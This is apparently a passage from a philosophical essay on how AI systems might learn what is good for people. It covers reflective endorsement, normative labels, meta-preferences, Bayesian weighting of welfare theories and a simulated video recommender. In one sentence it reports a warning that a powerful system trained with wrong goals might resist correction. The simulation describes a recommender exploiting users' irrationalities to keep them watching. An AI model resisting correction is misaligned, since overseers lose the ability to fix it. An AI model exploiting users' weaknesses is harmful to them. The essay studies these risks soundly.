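In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) explains the difference between evidential and constitutive claims by asking whether desires track what is good for a person, as a watch tracks the time, or make it good. The watch analogy is from the philosopher David Enoch, who argued that we have a reason to replace a watch's battery only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, the watch could never be wrong. Enoch concluded that philosophers have no good reason to appeal to better-informed desires unless they think desires help us detect something that doesn't depend on them.

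Sobel replies with an analogy to tasting ice cream. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we might have her clear her palate between tastings, so that she responds to the flavour itself and not to the taste of toothpaste. We can do this without assuming that one flavour is best for her regardless of what she likes. Similarly, a desire theorist can want people to be well informed so that their desires respond to what an option would really be like.

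If Sobel is right, we can't tell from the way a system helps people reflect whether its designer is using a method or a theory. Either way, the designer could tell the woman how scrolling affects her sleep and suggest that she try a month of each kind of evening. The two differ in whether her final answer could be wrong. If welfare is what she would endorse after ideal reflection, she has no chance of endorsing the worse option after such reflection. A designer who uses reflection only as a method allows some chance of this, say 0.1. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that the option she endorsed is better by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and other evidence can still outweigh it.

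This can change the advice. Suppose she reflects as well as anyone could and endorses a life of scrolling. Nearly everyone else who reflects equally well thinks such a life is bad for the person living it, however content that person is. On the endorsement theory, her endorsement makes the life good for her. Someone using the method would also treat the other people's judgements as evidence, and might conclude that she is mistaken about her own good.

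So trusting reflective judgement need not be a theory of wellbeing, and supporters of all three theories can use it as a method. Bronsteen and colleagues say that most, if not all, contemporary theorists treat ordinary people's intuitions as data. A hedonist can do so and then argue that some intuitions mislead us. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein, for example, argued that the desire for pleasure shapes all our other desires, including the desire for reality that leads people to refuse the experience machine.

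But theorists won't agree on how much weight to give these judgements. Some agree with Railton that what is good for someone must be able to attract her, which gives them a special reason to take account of what people care about on reflection. An objective-list theorist who disagrees with Railton can more easily say that most people are wrong about their own good. So a designer can't decide how much the judgements count as evidence without favouring one side a little, even if he rules out no theory.

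### Labels and meta-preferences

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe semi-supervised learning as a way to give a system the judgements it needs. In unsupervised learning, a machine looks for patterns in raw data, while in semi-supervised learning, people label some of the data for it. Since behaviour alone doesn't determine what people value, they argue that a machine can learn human values only with some labels, and that these labels are normative assumptions. A typical one is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Programmers may add such labels without noticing, because they seem too obvious to count as assumptions.

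Some of the assumptions are meta-preferences, which concern how to resolve conflicts among a person's preferences or how to improve them. Two of their examples are the view that moral values matter more than tastes and a person's wish to lose her unconscious prejudices and fears. The woman with the phone might want the system to follow her morning preferences when they conflict with her late-night ones. A system that did so would settle the conflict by her standard rather than the designer's.

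The system can't learn what welfare is from her meta-preference, though. She could hold it because she thinks reading is more pleasant in the long run, because she cares more about what she wants in the morning, or because she thinks literature is good for people. Meta-preferences can also conflict. At eleven at night, she may wish she took her morning resolutions less seriously.

Designers could instead label cases directly, marking evenings as good or bad for the people who spent them. Suppose someone labels 100 evenings, and the theories agree about 90 of them. The labels on those 90 are equally likely whichever theory is true, so only the other ten can favour one theory over another. If the labeller is a hedonist, each of those ten labels might be nine times as likely under hedonism as under its rivals. The odds in favour of hedonism then rise by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.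 The system becomes almost certain of hedonism because the labeller believes it. Using labellers who disagree could prevent this false certainty, but the system would then mainly learn how opinion is divided.

Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to try some assumptions, watch what the system does, and refine the assumptions in a loop, rather than write them all down in advance. They warn that the system has the wrong goals until the loop is finished, and that a powerful system might resist correction. The programmers also have to know when to stop. Presumably they stop when the system's verdicts look right to them, in which case they are relying on their own judgement of what is good for people.

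Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender shows how easily such a judgement can enter a model. Each video has five features that appeal to users' preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit their irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. A system that knew everything about its users and tried to make them finish each video succeeded about 77% of the time, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose the videos they would most prefer got them to finish only 46% of the time, but left them better off. These results depend on Gorman and Armstrong's stipulations that users benefit only from having their preferences satisfied and that cliff-hangers exploit irrationality. A hedonist who enjoys suspense would have classified cliff-hangers differently.

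### Theories that nobody listed

Bayes's theorem multiplies a theory's starting probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a theory that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the system observes. Leaving a theory off the system's list of candidates has the same effect.

Suppose the designer lists only hedonism and the desire theory, with a probability of 0.5 each. The system asks five thoughtful people about Rawls's grass-counter, who wants nothing more than to count blades of grass and enjoys doing it. Each judges independently that his life is going badly for him. Say each judgement has a likelihood of 0.05 under hedonism, 0.1 under the desire theory and 0.8 under an objective-list theory. Each answer doubles the odds in favour of the desire theory, so after five answers its probability is 32/33, or about 97%. The system then gives a high probability to a theory on which all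 five people were probably wrong, because the only listed alternative made their answers even less likely.

The designer could guard against this by reserving some probability for "none of the above". This option needs likelihoods too, and an unknown theory doesn't supply any, so he might give each yes-or-no answer a likelihood of 0.5. If he gives this option a probability of 0.1 and each listed theory 0.45, the same five answers raise the option's probability to more than 0.99. The system would then have learned that something is missing from its list, but not what, so it still couldn't determine what is good for the grass-counter. And if the designer thinks the five people were merely snobbish about grass, he will give their answers the same likelihood on every theory, and the answers won't raise the probability of "none of the above".

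He would also be wise to list many more theories, including mixtures. Three pure theories leave out the view, which Bronsteen and colleagues attribute to most people, that happiness, satisfied desire and achievement all matter. Their results also suggest that happiness may matter most to people who are miserable, which a formula with one fixed weight for each good would miss. A system could search millions of formulas, but none could include a good, such as friends' loyalty, that is missing from its records.

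A system also has to give advice before it has settled on a theory, which requires knowing how the theories' scales compare as well as how probable each theory is. In the woman's choice between a series and a demanding course, the hedonist scored the series at 7 and the course at 3, while the objective-list theorist scored them at 3 and 9. If hedonism has a probability of one third and the objective-list theory two-thirds, the average is 4.3 for the series and 7 for the course. But the theories use different scales. If one of the hedonist's points is worth four of the objective-list theorist's, the averages become 11.3 and 10, and the series scores higher. No observation of the woman's evenings could show how many of one theory's points equal one of the other's, so the designer has to supply that number.
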